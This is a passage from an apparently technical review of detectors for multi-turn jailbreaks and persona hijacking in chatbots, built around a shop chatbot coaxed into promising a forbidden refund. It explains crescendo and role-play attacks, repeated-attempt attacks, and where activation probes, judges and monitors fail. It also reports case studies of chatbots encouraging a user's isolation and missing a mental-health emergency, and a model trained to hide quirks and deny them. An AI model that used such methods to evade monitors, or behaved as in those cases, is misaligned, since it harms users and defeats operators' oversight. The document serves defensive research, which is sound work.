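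The five guard models in the comparison had no such training, and their average leads were all negative, from −0.89 to −0.07. WildGuard checked replies for harm, so it had little chance of a positive lead. The closest competitor, TARS, retrains the chatbot to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm. TARS had leads of 0.31 to 0.55, shorter than SafeDream's, but its false-positive rates of 4.2% to 5.9% were lower on all three collections.

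SafeDream adds less than 5 milliseconds of delay per exchange, and up to 100 more when it runs the simulation. However, it needs access to the chatbot's activations, and Yan and colleagues tested it only with Qwen2.5-7B. To use it with another model, an operator would have to find a suitable layer again and retrain the system. Yan and colleagues also warn that it may need retraining for unfamiliar kinds of attack.

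### TRACE puts the assessment into words

TRACE has the chatbot assess the conversation itself instead of using a separate detector. Before each reply, the chatbot writes an assessment that the user doesn't see. It lists any of 11 signs of manipulation it finds, such as a claim of authority, gradual escalation or the use of an earlier refusal as leverage. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, and rates each from 1 to 10. From these it derives a risk score from 1 to 5. The chatbot answers normally at 1 or 2, gives only general information at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

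The innocent reading of the table customer's request in turn 9 might be that she wants a clear answer, and the hostile reading that she is turning a tentative opinion into a promise. Staff could read both and judge whether the decision made sense, which they can't do with only a probability. But TRACE learned from attacks that sought dangerous content, so it might not treat an unauthorised refund as harmful unless the shop trained or instructed it to.

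Miah and colleagues collected 4,000 attacks by running five automated attack programs, including Crescendo, against chatbots. They added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example assessments, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate them.

The model then produced eight answers to each training example and was rewarded for the better ones. The reward scheme penalised a risk score one point too low twice as heavily as a score one point too high, because missing an attack is the more serious mistake. To discourage needless refusals, it penalised refusing a benign request as heavily as answering it with harmful content.

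Miah and colleagues tested the finished chatbot by running seven attack programs against it live, each with the same 120 harmful goals, which they had kept out of the training data. The table gives the share of goals each program achieved. STAIR, the strongest competing method on average, also trains the model to reason before it answers.

| Attack program | Used in TRACE's training | No defence | STAIR | TRACE |
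|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Yes | 74.2% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| X-Teaming | Yes | 90.8% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| ActorAttack | Yes | 45.0% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | Yes | 98.3% | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| ICON | Yes | 86.7% | 69.2% | 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | No | 80.8% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA | No | 48.3% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Average | | 74.9% | 31.4% | 14.5% |

TRACE's advantage over STAIR comes almost entirely from the five attack programs in its training data. Those programs succeed on average 12.5% of the time against TRACE and 35.2% against STAIR. The two programs that weren't in the training data average 19.6% against TRACE and 22.1% against STAIR, and on AMA the difference is one goal out of 120. TRACE still helps a great deal against these two programs, which averaged 64.6% with no defence. STAIR did better than TRACE against Crescendo.

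STAIR's caution led to many unnecessary refusals. On two sets of sensitive but harmless prompts, it fully answered 44.1% and 62.0%, while TRACE answered 93.0% and 93.6%, about the same as the untrained model. These sets contain only single prompts, so they don't measure how TRACE treats an honest user in a long, difficult conversation.

Miah and colleagues also tracked how TRACE's assessments changed from one exchange to the next. TRACE detected at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of attacks at the first exchange and 85% by the seventh, when it declined 76% of requests. Some of the increase may reflect which attacks lasted that long, because several of the attack programs stop once they succeed. The paper doesn't measure lead time.

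The assessment adds an average of 251 tokens per reply in benign conversations and 521 during attacks. If Otto's usual answer is 50 tokens long, Otto would write about six times as much text for an ordinary customer, who would have to wait for it. An operator would also need to retrain the chatbot, which is rarely possible with a rented model. The approach also worked on a second model, Qwen3-8B, where it cut the average attack success rate from 77.0% to 13.8%.

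### PsychoPass and the path of a conversation

*PsychoPass* measures how a conversation moves from message to message, ignoring what individual messages mean. It turns every message into a list of up to 4,096 numbers, either an embedding or a set of word statistics, and treats each list as a point on a path. Two of its measurements are the total distance L along the path and the straight-line distance D from the first point to the last. The ratio D / L measures how direct the path is.

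Suppose three messages lie at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4) on a flat map. The path through them is 3 + 4 = 7 units long, but its ends are only 5 units apart, so its directness is 5/7, or about 0.71. Other measurements record sudden jumps and long runs in which one of the numbers keeps falling. A simple classifier uses all the measurements to estimate whether an attack will succeed.

The data consist of 7,525 automated crescendo attacks on four chatbots and include no benign conversations. The attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time. The classifier learned to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, so its "false positives" are failed attacks that it labeled successful, and the results don't measure how many customers it would flag.

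The classifier's initial ROC-AUC of 0.991 was almost entirely an effect of conversation length. Attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 exchanges on average, while every failed attack ran to the limit of eight. Removing the number of exchanges from the classifier's input made no difference, because the length of the path carried the same information.

The researchers then kept only conversations with at least six exchanges and cut them all to six. The ROC-AUC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they converted each ROC-AUC into a distance d between the two groups, on the assumption that the scores in both follow bell curves of equal width:

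d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(ROC-AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A ROC-AUC of 0.991 gives a distance of 3.35, and 0.70 gives 0.74. Under their model, the squares of the length and shape components add up to the squared distance, so length accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²) / 3.35², or about 95%, of it.

That estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups of conversations. Only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful attacks lasted six exchanges, so the second figure covers attacks that were unusually slow to succeed. *PsychoPass* recommends that researchers report results both with and without making the conversations equal in length. Zscaler's paper doesn't do this, although its benign test conversations include 278 long ones to discourage the detector from relying on length.

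The remaining signal appears early but is weak. With only the first two exchanges, the classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.61. Of the attacks it flagged at that point, 31% went on to succeed, compared with 22% of all attacks in the sample. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.49 on the same two exchanges, but the researchers had trained their own classifier on this kind of attack and used Llama Guard as released. With all six exchanges, Llama Guard's flags were more precise than the classifier's (43% against 32%), but it found far fewer of the successful attacks.

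### What an operator would need for each

| | Zscaler's detector | SafeDream | TRACE | PsychoPass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text of the latest 24 turns | Activations after each user message, and the message itself | Full text so far | Positions of all messages as points |
| Earliest alarm | Before a reply, but the test scored only whole conversations | Before a reply, sometimes with a positive lead | Before a reply, as part of writing it | After two exchanges in the test |
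| Added cost | A separate model with 278 million parameters | Under 5 milliseconds per exchange, up to 100 more for simulations | Retraining the chatbot, and 251 to 521 extra tokens per reply | Word statistics or embeddings, and a simple classifier |
| Test attacks | Recorded, from 14 sources | Recorded, from three collections | Live, from seven programs | Recorded, all automated crescendos |
| Benign comparison | Real and synthetic conversations, mostly on other topics | Synthetic conversations on the same topics | Single sensitive prompts | None |

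The furniture shop could run Zscaler's detector beside a rented chatbot, because the detector needs only the text of the conversation. The shop could also compute the measurements in *PsychoPass*, but before relying on them it would have to find out what values they take in its customers' conversations. SafeDream and TRACE require control over the model.

The scores don't show which system is best. SafeDream's false-positive rate of about 7% and the Zscaler detector's 2.8% come from different benign conversations, and matching the topics probably made SafeDream's task harder. TRACE's 14.5% is the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieved, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a recall comparable with the others. Results on SafeDialBench may not be comparable either, because Yan and colleagues used it with about 4,000 conversations and their own benign matches, while Hu and colleagues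 included 408 of its attacks in a much larger mixture.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

Most of these tests replay stored conversations. Hu and colleagues describe an attacker who chooses each message in response to the chatbot's replies, but the attacks in their collection had ended before the detector scored them. In a running service, an alarm might lead to a refusal, and the attacker would then try something else. In a replay, the attacker's messages stay the same. The detector's recall is therefore the share of recorded attacks it would have flagged, and Hu and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to future work.

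An attacker can get past a defence more often simply by trying more times. Miah and colleagues tested TRACE against AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that sends single messages and develops new strategies between attempts. It achieved 11.7% of the harmful goals within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. Reporting only the three-attempt result would therefore greatly underestimate what a patient attacker could do. TRACE still made a large difference, since AutoDAN-Turbo achieved 90.8% of the goals within ten attempts without it.

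Testing against only one kind of attack can be just as misleading. In the same study, ActorAttack and ICON each succeeded 7.5% of the time against NBF, a filter that scores a conversation by its distance from a learned safe region, but Chain-of-Attacks and X-Teaming succeeded 87.4% and 85.8% of the time, not far below their rates with no defence.

TRACE's live test is closer to real use than a replay because the attack programs could reword their requests after it refused them. They still followed methods that other researchers had developed before TRACE existed, and none targeted its assessment. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how the assessment works might try to manipulate it. To measure that risk, an operator would have to tell skilled testers how the system works, let them attack the running system many times, train the detector on what they found, and then have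 them try again.

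## Detecting a change of persona

A persona hijacking may need only one message, so a detector that looks for escalation can miss it. The attack changes the character the chatbot plays. An operator could watch for that change, but harmless role-play causes it too, as when the customer rehearsing her complaint asks Otto to play a manager.

The detector therefore has to check whether the chatbot still follows its operator's rules while playing a role. If the rehearsing customer asks when her money will arrive, Otto should step out of the role and explain that the refund was pretend. In the other conversation, Otto promises a real refund as Margit, though its voice may have changed equally in both.

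Researchers can build this distinction into their test data. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), which studies jailbreak detection from activations, puts benign and harmful goals into the same kind of fictional framing. In one benign example, a novelist asks for a scene in which colleagues work out how to get home safely after drinking. A detector that had learned to recognise only the novelist framing would flag this request along with the harmful ones.

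### A language model as the judge

The taxonomy in *Guarding the Guardrails* has a family of impersonation and fiction attacks with three main techniques. Role play gives the chatbot a character. Benign context framing presents a forbidden request as, for example, research or a game. Fictional framing puts the request in a joke or a story. Only role play necessarily replaces the chatbot's character, so the family covers more than persona hijacking.

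The researchers tested whether this taxonomy helped OpenAI's language model GPT-5 recognise attacks. They gave it the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks, once without the taxonomy and once with it, and asked it to name the technique or answer "benign".

| GPT-5's verdict | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Recognised the attack both times | 58 |
| Recognised it only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Recognised it only without the taxonomy | 2 |
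| Missed it both times | 18 |

Recall rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the test included no benign conversations, so we can't tell whether the taxonomy helped GPT-5 recognise attacks or whether a long list of attack techniques made it readier to call anything an attack. Running the same two prompts on harmless role-play would help settle this. *Guarding the Guardrails* treats false alarms as the less serious error, but a shop might disagree if they turn away paying customers.

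The researchers also left out every attack on rules written into the system prompt, because they considered the user's intent too subjective to judge. This removed 94 of the 185 successful attacks, including the ones most like an attempt to get around Otto's returns policy. A judge that receives only the user's messages can't detect that a refund after eleven weeks breaks a rule.

The paper groups its results by the attacker's goal, so it is unknown how well GPT-5 recognised persona attacks. A second test suggests that its labels would be unreliable. GPT-5 read each conversation without the chatbot's last reply and had to name the techniques. Its average recall for the seven families was 22% without the taxonomy and 26% with it. An operator could use such a judge to find suspicious conversations, but not to count the persona hijackings among them.

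Simpler text statistics seem unpromising. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested persona prompts and other fluent attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions*, and a filter for unusual text caught none of them.

An operator could test the chatbot's rules directly instead. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures persona drift in long coding sessions without an attacker. It asks the model 25 probe questions at different points and compares the answers with those the model gives after filler text. It also tests whether the model still follows a simple formatting rule, a check that needs no judge. The furniture shop could adapt this by giving a copy of Otto the conversation so far and asking whether a customer may return an eleven-week-old sofa. If the copy agrees to a refund, the returns policy no longer holds, whatever voice Otto is using. Each check requires an extra reply, and *ContextEcho* does not show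 how many hijackings it would catch.

### The Assistant Axis

A chatbot's activations may also show that it has left its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that separates the default assistant from other characters. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

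They first had each model play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. Each role had five versions of its instructions, and the model answered the same 240 questions under every version, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second language model discarded answers in which the first had not really adopted the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers, and did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

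axis = average for the default assistant − average over the other roles

The score for a new reply is the projection of its average activation onto the axis, or how far the reply lies in that direction.

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers. The default assistant averages (7, 5), while a pirate averages (1, 1), a poet (3, 4) and a detective (5, 1). The average over the three roles is (3, 2), so the axis is (7, 5) − (3, 2) = (4, 3). Its length is 5, and dividing the axis by its length gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The projection of a reply with activations (x, y) is 0.8x + 0.6y, which is 8.6 for the default assistant and 3.6 for the average role.

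With invented activations, Otto's replies in the persona hijacking might score as follows.

| Turn | Otto's reply | Activations | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Explains that the return period has ended | (7, 4) | 8.0 |
| 4 | Greets the customer as Margit | (4, 3) | 5.0 |
| 6 | Drops the role and repeats the policy | (6, 5) | 7.8 |
| 8 | Grants the refund as Margit | (3, 3) | 4.2 |

If the shop set an alarm for projections below 6, it would go off at turn 4, before Otto had promised anything. It would probably also go off when Otto played a manager so that the customer could rehearse her complaint.

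The axis doesn't seem to result merely from how the researchers defined it. They also calculated the direction along which the roles differed most, leaving out the default assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default assistant lay close to the consultants' end.

### From a new voice to a broken rule

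Lu and colleagues came closest to testing a detector when they examined whether a reply's projection predicts later harm. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges and recorded the projection of each reply. They then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer.

The correlation between the first projection and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers, while replies far from it sometimes did. A low projection could therefore serve as a first check to select conversations for closer review. The paper sets no alarm threshold and gives no recall or false-positive rate, so an operator can't tell how many conversations would need review.

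An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. This can happen because projecting onto one axis discards any other differences between the characters, including whether they are likely to do harm. In the two-number example, an angel at (5, 0) and a demon at (2, 4) both have a projection of 4.0.

A normal projection doesn't prove that a conversation is safe either. In one case study, a user told Qwen to be a broker of illegal financial information. The projection started far outside the assistant's normal range and moved into it after several practical questions. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. It had consistently complied before, so the return to normal did reduce the danger, but an alarm based on the projection alone would have missed the runs where Qwen didn't refuse.

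Another direction might separate the angel from the demon. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, each of which is a direction for a single trait, derived from a description of that trait. According to Lu and colleagues, this work covered traits such as flattery, a tendency to make things up and ethical alignment, and showed that the vectors can reveal changes in a model's character caused by further training. Catching a customer who turns Otto into Margit is a different task from monitoring a model during training, and published tests of persona vectors on hijacked conversations are hard to find.

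Activations may also contain evidence about the request itself. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) placed harmful requests and harmless counterparts in the same role-play settings. It measured how strongly the model's activations differed between the two along a given direction, compared with the same requests outside role-play. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as it is outside role-play, and 0 means there is none.

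| | At the request | Where the reply begins |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play made the model stop refusing | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| The model still refused | Not compared here | 0.26 to 0.30 |

These figures come from later layers of three models. When the role-play worked, the model's activations at the request still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but activations at the start of the reply did so much less. A detector that reads activations only at the start of the reply could therefore miss evidence present a few words earlier. The experiments also suggest that the character often contributes less to such an attack than the surrounding story and instructions do, which is another reason not to monitor the voice alone.

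Chowdhury and colleagues compared averages over many requests and did not build a detector. Two groups can have clearly different averages while many of their members overlap, so recall can't be calculated from these scores. The results on harmful requests also don't indicate that Otto's activations would mark a refund as forbidden.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a classifier on activations, using prompts that mostly try to override the model's persona, cancel its safety rules or frame a request as role-play. It reports that jailbreaks and benign prompts become reliably separable in the model's early layers. The held-out test uses 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts. A single false alarm would be a rate of 1%, so the test is too small to show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough for a busy service.

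### Drift without an attacker

A chatbot can also leave its default character when nobody is trying to make it do so. Lu and colleagues tested three chatbots in conversations of up to 15 turns, with three other language models playing the users. The chatbots stayed close to their default character when the simulated users wanted help with coding or writing, but all three moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

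The case studies trace drift to a single jailbreak, slow escalation over a long conversation, or the subject of an ordinary conversation in which the user isn't trying to cause trouble. In the last case, an alarm can correctly detect that the chatbot has drifted but wrongly flag the user as an attacker.

Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability tended to come before low projections, and even a furniture shop may receive such messages. A customer might explain that she is returning her late husband's armchair. If Otto's projection then fell, the shop would have good reason to bring in a member of staff, but no reason to block her as an attacker. Requests for a particular authorial voice had a similar effect, so a customer who asked for a comic poem about his new sofa could trigger the same alarm.

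Most of the movement seems to depend on the latest message. Using only the text of that message, the researchers could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. An operator could therefore check each reply by itself and still get much of the information the axis offers. The history still matters, because what a user writes next depends on what came before.

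These users were simulated. People read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations may differ and suggest repeating the experiment with human users.

### Keeping the persona in place

Most of the experiments with the Assistant Axis concern prevention. The main test used 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. Without intervention, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the questions without the persona.

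They then tried activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a chosen minimum. If h stands for a model's activations, v for the axis with length 1, and τ for the minimum, the new activations are

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h·v is the projection. In the example, Otto's greeting as Margit has activations (4, 3) and a projection of 5. If the minimum is 6, the formula adds 1 × (0.8, 0.6), giving (4.8, 3.6), which has a projection of exactly 6. It leaves replies that are already above the minimum unchanged.

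Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. This reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without an overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If 65% to 88% of attacks succeed without capping, a 60% reduction still leaves 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose these settings from many because they worked best on these jailbreaks, so they might work somewhat less well on new ones.

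The minimum that worked best for capping would be a poor alarm threshold because it was close to the average projection of ordinary assistant replies. If such replies are spread evenly around their average, an alarm at that level would go off for about half of them. Capping can use this minimum because it adjusts the activations only slightly when a reply falls just below it.

Capping also doesn't prevent all role-play. In the financial broker case study, the capped model still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. It is less certain that the model still plays harmless characters well, because none of the four capability tests measured that.

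Other interventions show more clearly that a model's persona is separate from whether it follows its rules. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) finds one direction in the activations for personas and another for refusal. Suppressing only the persona direction left 79.5% of role-play attacks successful, strengthening only refusal left 38.0%, and doing both left 17.5%. So a model may still answer a forbidden question after it drops the persona. The detector that triggers this intervention had no false positives on the test's provocative but harmless prompts. This is encouraging, but harmless role-play would be a harder test.

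Reversing the internal effect of a role-play scenario can make a chatbot refuse too many harmless requests. When Chowdhury and colleagues tried this, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. A shop that used such a method without first checking for role-play could make its chatbot much less useful.

### A second persona that reviews the reply

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) use a second persona as the detector in *Split Personality Training*. They train a small set of extra weights that turns the model into an honest reviewer of its own behaviour. These weights are off while the chatbot writes its reply. The service then switches them on and adds an instruction about what to look for, and the reviewer writes an assessment ending in "pass" or "fail". Neither the user nor the chatbot receives this text, so an overcautious reviewer can't make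 the chatbot more reluctant to help.

This arrangement suits role-play because the reviewer can be instructed to check for broken rules rather than changes in voice. The shop could have the reviewer check whether Otto promised a refund that the policy doesn't allow. TRACE also puts its assessment into words, but it does so before the reply and uses the same weights to generate both.

The main test concerned hidden behaviour rather than jailbreaks. It used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to give answers with certain invented quirks and to deny doing so. The reviewer flagged 96.6% of the answers that contained a quirk and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the clean ones. An ordinary copy of Llama, judging the same answers from outside, flagged 46.1% of those with a quirk and 1.7% of the clean ones. The reviewer evidently had access to information that wasn't in the answers.

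In a separate test on Qwen and Gemma models, Dietz and colleagues tried role-play jailbreaks and another known technique. They counted a failure when the main model produced harmful content and the reviewer passed it. This never happened in 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, but the reviewer was weaker when attackers targeted it directly.

Thirty attempts without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The evidence is weaker if the main model refused some of the requests, because those attempts gave the reviewer nothing harmful to catch. The 4.7% false-positive rate comes from the test with invented quirks, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer would flag a customer's harmless game.

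In another comparison, the reviewer was more accurate than simple probes. It was right 93.9% of the time on kinds of misbehaviour that appeared in training, compared with 88.2% for the probes, and 90.6% of the time on unfamiliar kinds, compared with 81.0%. However, it needs more computation because it has to write a text. A version that needs less, because it reuses the chatbot's stored computations, reached only 84.8% to 87.3% on the main test, compared with 96.0% for the full version. The operator also needs access to the model's weights, and has to hold back each reply until the review is finished if it wants to stop a bad promise from reaching the customer.

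All the training conversations were in English and had a single turn. Otto's transformation into Margit takes several turns, and Otto temporarily returns to the policy partway through. In informal trials, the reviewer seemed to handle longer conversations, but the researchers did not measure this systematically. Its written assessments were sometimes correct even when its final verdict was wrong, so staff should read the assessment before acting on a "pass".

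### How the testing compares, and what companion chatbots add

Researchers have tested persona detection much less than crescendo detection. For crescendo attacks, the tests of Zscaler's detector and SafeDream measured both recall and false alarms on large collections. For personas, GPT-5 judged 91 attacks but no benign conversations. Measurements along the Assistant Axis correlate with later harm, but researchers haven't tested an alarm based on them. The honest reviewer's best-known result is for a different kind of misbehaviour.

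Some of the larger tests include persona attacks. The XGuard collection consists mainly of them, and SafeDream caught most of the attacks in XGuard-Train. If the two collections have a similar mix, SafeDream may have had the largest test of persona detection so far. But the benign conversations in that test were not chosen as examples of harmless role-play, so the result does not show how many innocent role-players SafeDream would flag.

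This matters most for companion and role-play services, where users expect a character. Two case studies by Lu and colleagues resemble conversations on such a service. In one, a simulated user confided in Qwen, which gradually presented itself as the user's only companion and encouraged the user to withdraw from other people. In the other, Llama began to claim a special relationship with the user and failed to recognise signs of a mental health emergency. The projection fell in both conversations as the replies got worse. In replays of the same user messages with capping, both models suggested contact with other people.

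These are two selected conversations with simulated users, so we can't estimate an error rate from them. The chatbots also had no assigned character and began close to the default assistant, whereas a companion service gives its chatbot a name and a history from the start. In the two-number example, a chatbot the operator had set up as a pirate would have a projection of 1.4, so an alarm that triggers below 6 would go off at every reply.

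Such an operator would have to calculate the axis from the assigned character instead of the default assistant, and learn how much that character's projection varies in ordinary use. This baseline may also shift during a conversation. Earlier research that Lu and colleagues cite found that chatbots can lose an assigned persona within a few turns because they give less weight to the system prompt as the conversation grows. The operator would then need to distinguish hijacking from ordinary loss of the persona, and check in both cases whether the chatbot still follows the service's rules.

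## Signals inside the model during a crescendo

A crescendo attack can succeed without changing the chatbot's persona, and its messages may be as polite as any customer's. But before the model behind Otto can write the promise in turn 10, it has to connect "this" in the customer's request with its own earlier opinion about the scratch. If its activations then represent the request as forbidden, a detector could pick up that signal even though the words look harmless.

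*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence from three open models that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. The study examined activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the short formatting marker that follows it. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but those for harmless requests by the end of the marker. Some jailbreaks appear to weaken the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place.

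One experiment altered the model's activations directly. Each harmless request was followed by a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model would normally answer with "no". Shifting the activations in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "yes", while shifting them in the refusal direction still produced a "no". A detector built on the harmfulness signal did about as well as Llama Guard 3, or better, across several kinds of jailbreak.

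All of those jailbreaks were single prompts, though. A disguised prompt still contains a harmful request somewhere, whereas the last message of a crescendo may contain only a request for an edit.

The furniture shop rents its model, so it would have to rely on the model's developer to read such signals, or run its conversations through a separate open model and read that model's activations. The open model might represent a request differently from the model that answers customers.

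### The same reply with more history

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested whether the harmfulness signal persists through a crescendo. They used Meta's standard release of Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers, extra training that disrupts the model's activations when it begins to write harmful text. Automated crescendos still succeeded against the hardened version 54.2% of the time, compared with an average of 3.8% for single-prompt attacks in earlier research.

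For the main experiment, they carried out five successful crescendos by hand. They took the final, forbidden reply from each and ran the same text through the model several times, adding one more exchange of history each time. In Otto's case, the text would be the written promise from turn 10, which the model would process first after turn 9 alone, then after turns 7 to 9, and eventually after all the earlier turns. Because the reply stays the same, any change in the model's activations while processing it must come from the history.

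The researchers trained a small classifier to interpret the activations, using 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless examples, each a single prompt with its reply. The classifier labels every token of a reply as harmful or benign. It was right 99.7% of the time on the standard model and 99.9% on the hardened one. The researchers apparently split their data by token, so parts of the same reply may have been in both the training and test sets. Accuracy on new replies could therefore be lower.

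As the conversation history grew, the classifier labelled fewer of the forbidden reply's tokens as harmful. In most of the attacks, the largest drop came when the first exchange was added. With the full conversation included, the reply was closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones.

Three further tests help explain why:

- Replacing the history with a blunt request for the same content made the classifier label many more of the reply's tokens as harmful.
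- Putting the whole conversation into one user message made almost no difference, so the effect doesn't depend on the model treating the earlier replies as its own.
- Preventing the model from using its earlier replies raised the harmful share clearly in some attacks and very little in others.

Otto's earlier opinion that the scratch "appears to qualify" could therefore help make the later promise look ordinary, but the customer's messages alone might be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each request in a crescendo lacks explicit harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a benign region and it complies. Its reply then becomes part of the context for the next request.

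Five attacks on two closely related models can't show how general this is. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier may respond to some other difference between single prompts and crescendos. Length is one candidate, because each exchange that advances a crescendo also makes the text longer. A useful control would put the same forbidden reply after several exchanges about gardening. If the classifier still labelled fewer tokens as harmful, the escalation wouldn't be the cause.

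### Why training on single prompts falls short

A probe trained on single prompts can fail even on single prompts from other datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several open models, using one dataset of harmful prompts and one of benign prompts. The probes classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same datasets correctly, but did far worse on other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on prompts like those it was trained on but detected only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

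To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless but keep the sentence structure. The probes on Llama still flagged 75% to 91% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o then rephrased these requests so they no longer had the originals' form, the false alarm rates on two of the collections fell to 4% and 2%. The probes had largely learned how people phrase harmful requests in test collections. They also responded to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained them, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

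A model may represent harmfulness even when an ordinary probe fails to detect it. Activations contain a great deal of information, and a probe trained on narrow examples may use whatever separates those examples most easily. Zhao and colleagues tested harmless prompts that contained alarming words and found that the activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmless prompts.

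A crescendo like the table customer's contains neither the phrasing nor the alarming words that such a probe has learned to recognise. If the conversation history also moves the activations for the final reply towards those of benign examples, the probe has even less evidence of an attack.

One proposed remedy is to track how activations change. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a system for protecting private data handled by AI agents, defines an "activation velocity" for each turn t. If a(t) stands for the activations after the model has processed the history up to turn t, then

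velocity at t = (a(t) − a(t − 1)) / Δt

where Δt is the interval between the two measurements. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers and move from (2, 1) to (3, 2) to (4, 3). Each point might be normal by itself, but both steps are (1, 1), and a detector could learn that repeated steps in this direction often precede a violation. It would also need examples of innocent narrowing, since the shopper who gradually settles on a grey sofa may produce steady steps too. SafeDream's results suggest that following activations between exchanges can work, at least on attacks from a collection used in training.

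### A detector based on gradients

Gradients are another internal signal, besides activations. A gradient is a list with one number for each of a model's parameters, the adjustable values that determine its behaviour. Each number shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's error on a given text. Developers normally use gradients to train models, but *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, published in September 2026, adapts GradSafe, an existing gradient-based detector for single prompts, to conversations.

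GradSafe adds a short agreement, "Sure", after the user's text and calculates the gradient for that agreement. In a model trained to refuse, unsafe requests tend to produce similar gradients in a small set of parameters that matter for safety. GradSafe averages the gradients for some known unsafe prompts and stores the result as the unsafe direction u. It then compares the gradient g for a new text with this direction, using cosine similarity:

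score = (g · u) / (length of g × length of u)

The score is 1 if the message's gradient and u point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, with only two parameters and u = (3, 4), a blunt request with the gradient (3, 4) scores 25 / (5 × 5) = 1, and a harmless message with the gradient (4, −3) scores 0. The calculation requires the model's weights and one backward pass, the computation that developers use in training, but the model doesn't have to generate a reply.

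The detector applies this score to a conversation using a sliding window. After each new user message, it joins the latest user messages, up to a chosen number, and scores them as one text. It keeps the highest score. With a three-message window, the table customer's last score would come from turns 5, 7 and 9. A separate full-history setting joins all the user's messages and scores them once. The detector never receives the chatbot's replies, because the aim is to stop a conversation before the model answers.

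The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and compared the 537 human-written attacks in MHJ with 2,000 WildChat conversations of similar length. A second test replaced the human attacks with the 149 successful automated crescendos. A third repeated the main test on Qwen2.5-7B, using a new unsafe direction calculated for that model. The table gives the ROC-AUC for different window sizes.

| Attacks and model | 1 message | 2 messages | 3 messages | 7 messages | Full history |
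|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks, Llama 3.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Automated crescendos, Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Human attacks, Qwen2.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Even the best result, 0.81, would be hard to use in a service. At a threshold that flags 10% of the WildChat conversations, the detector caught 51% of the human attacks.

### A threshold that didn't transfer

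With a three-message window, the same detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 against the 183 synthetic benign conversations, compared with 0.76 against WildChat.

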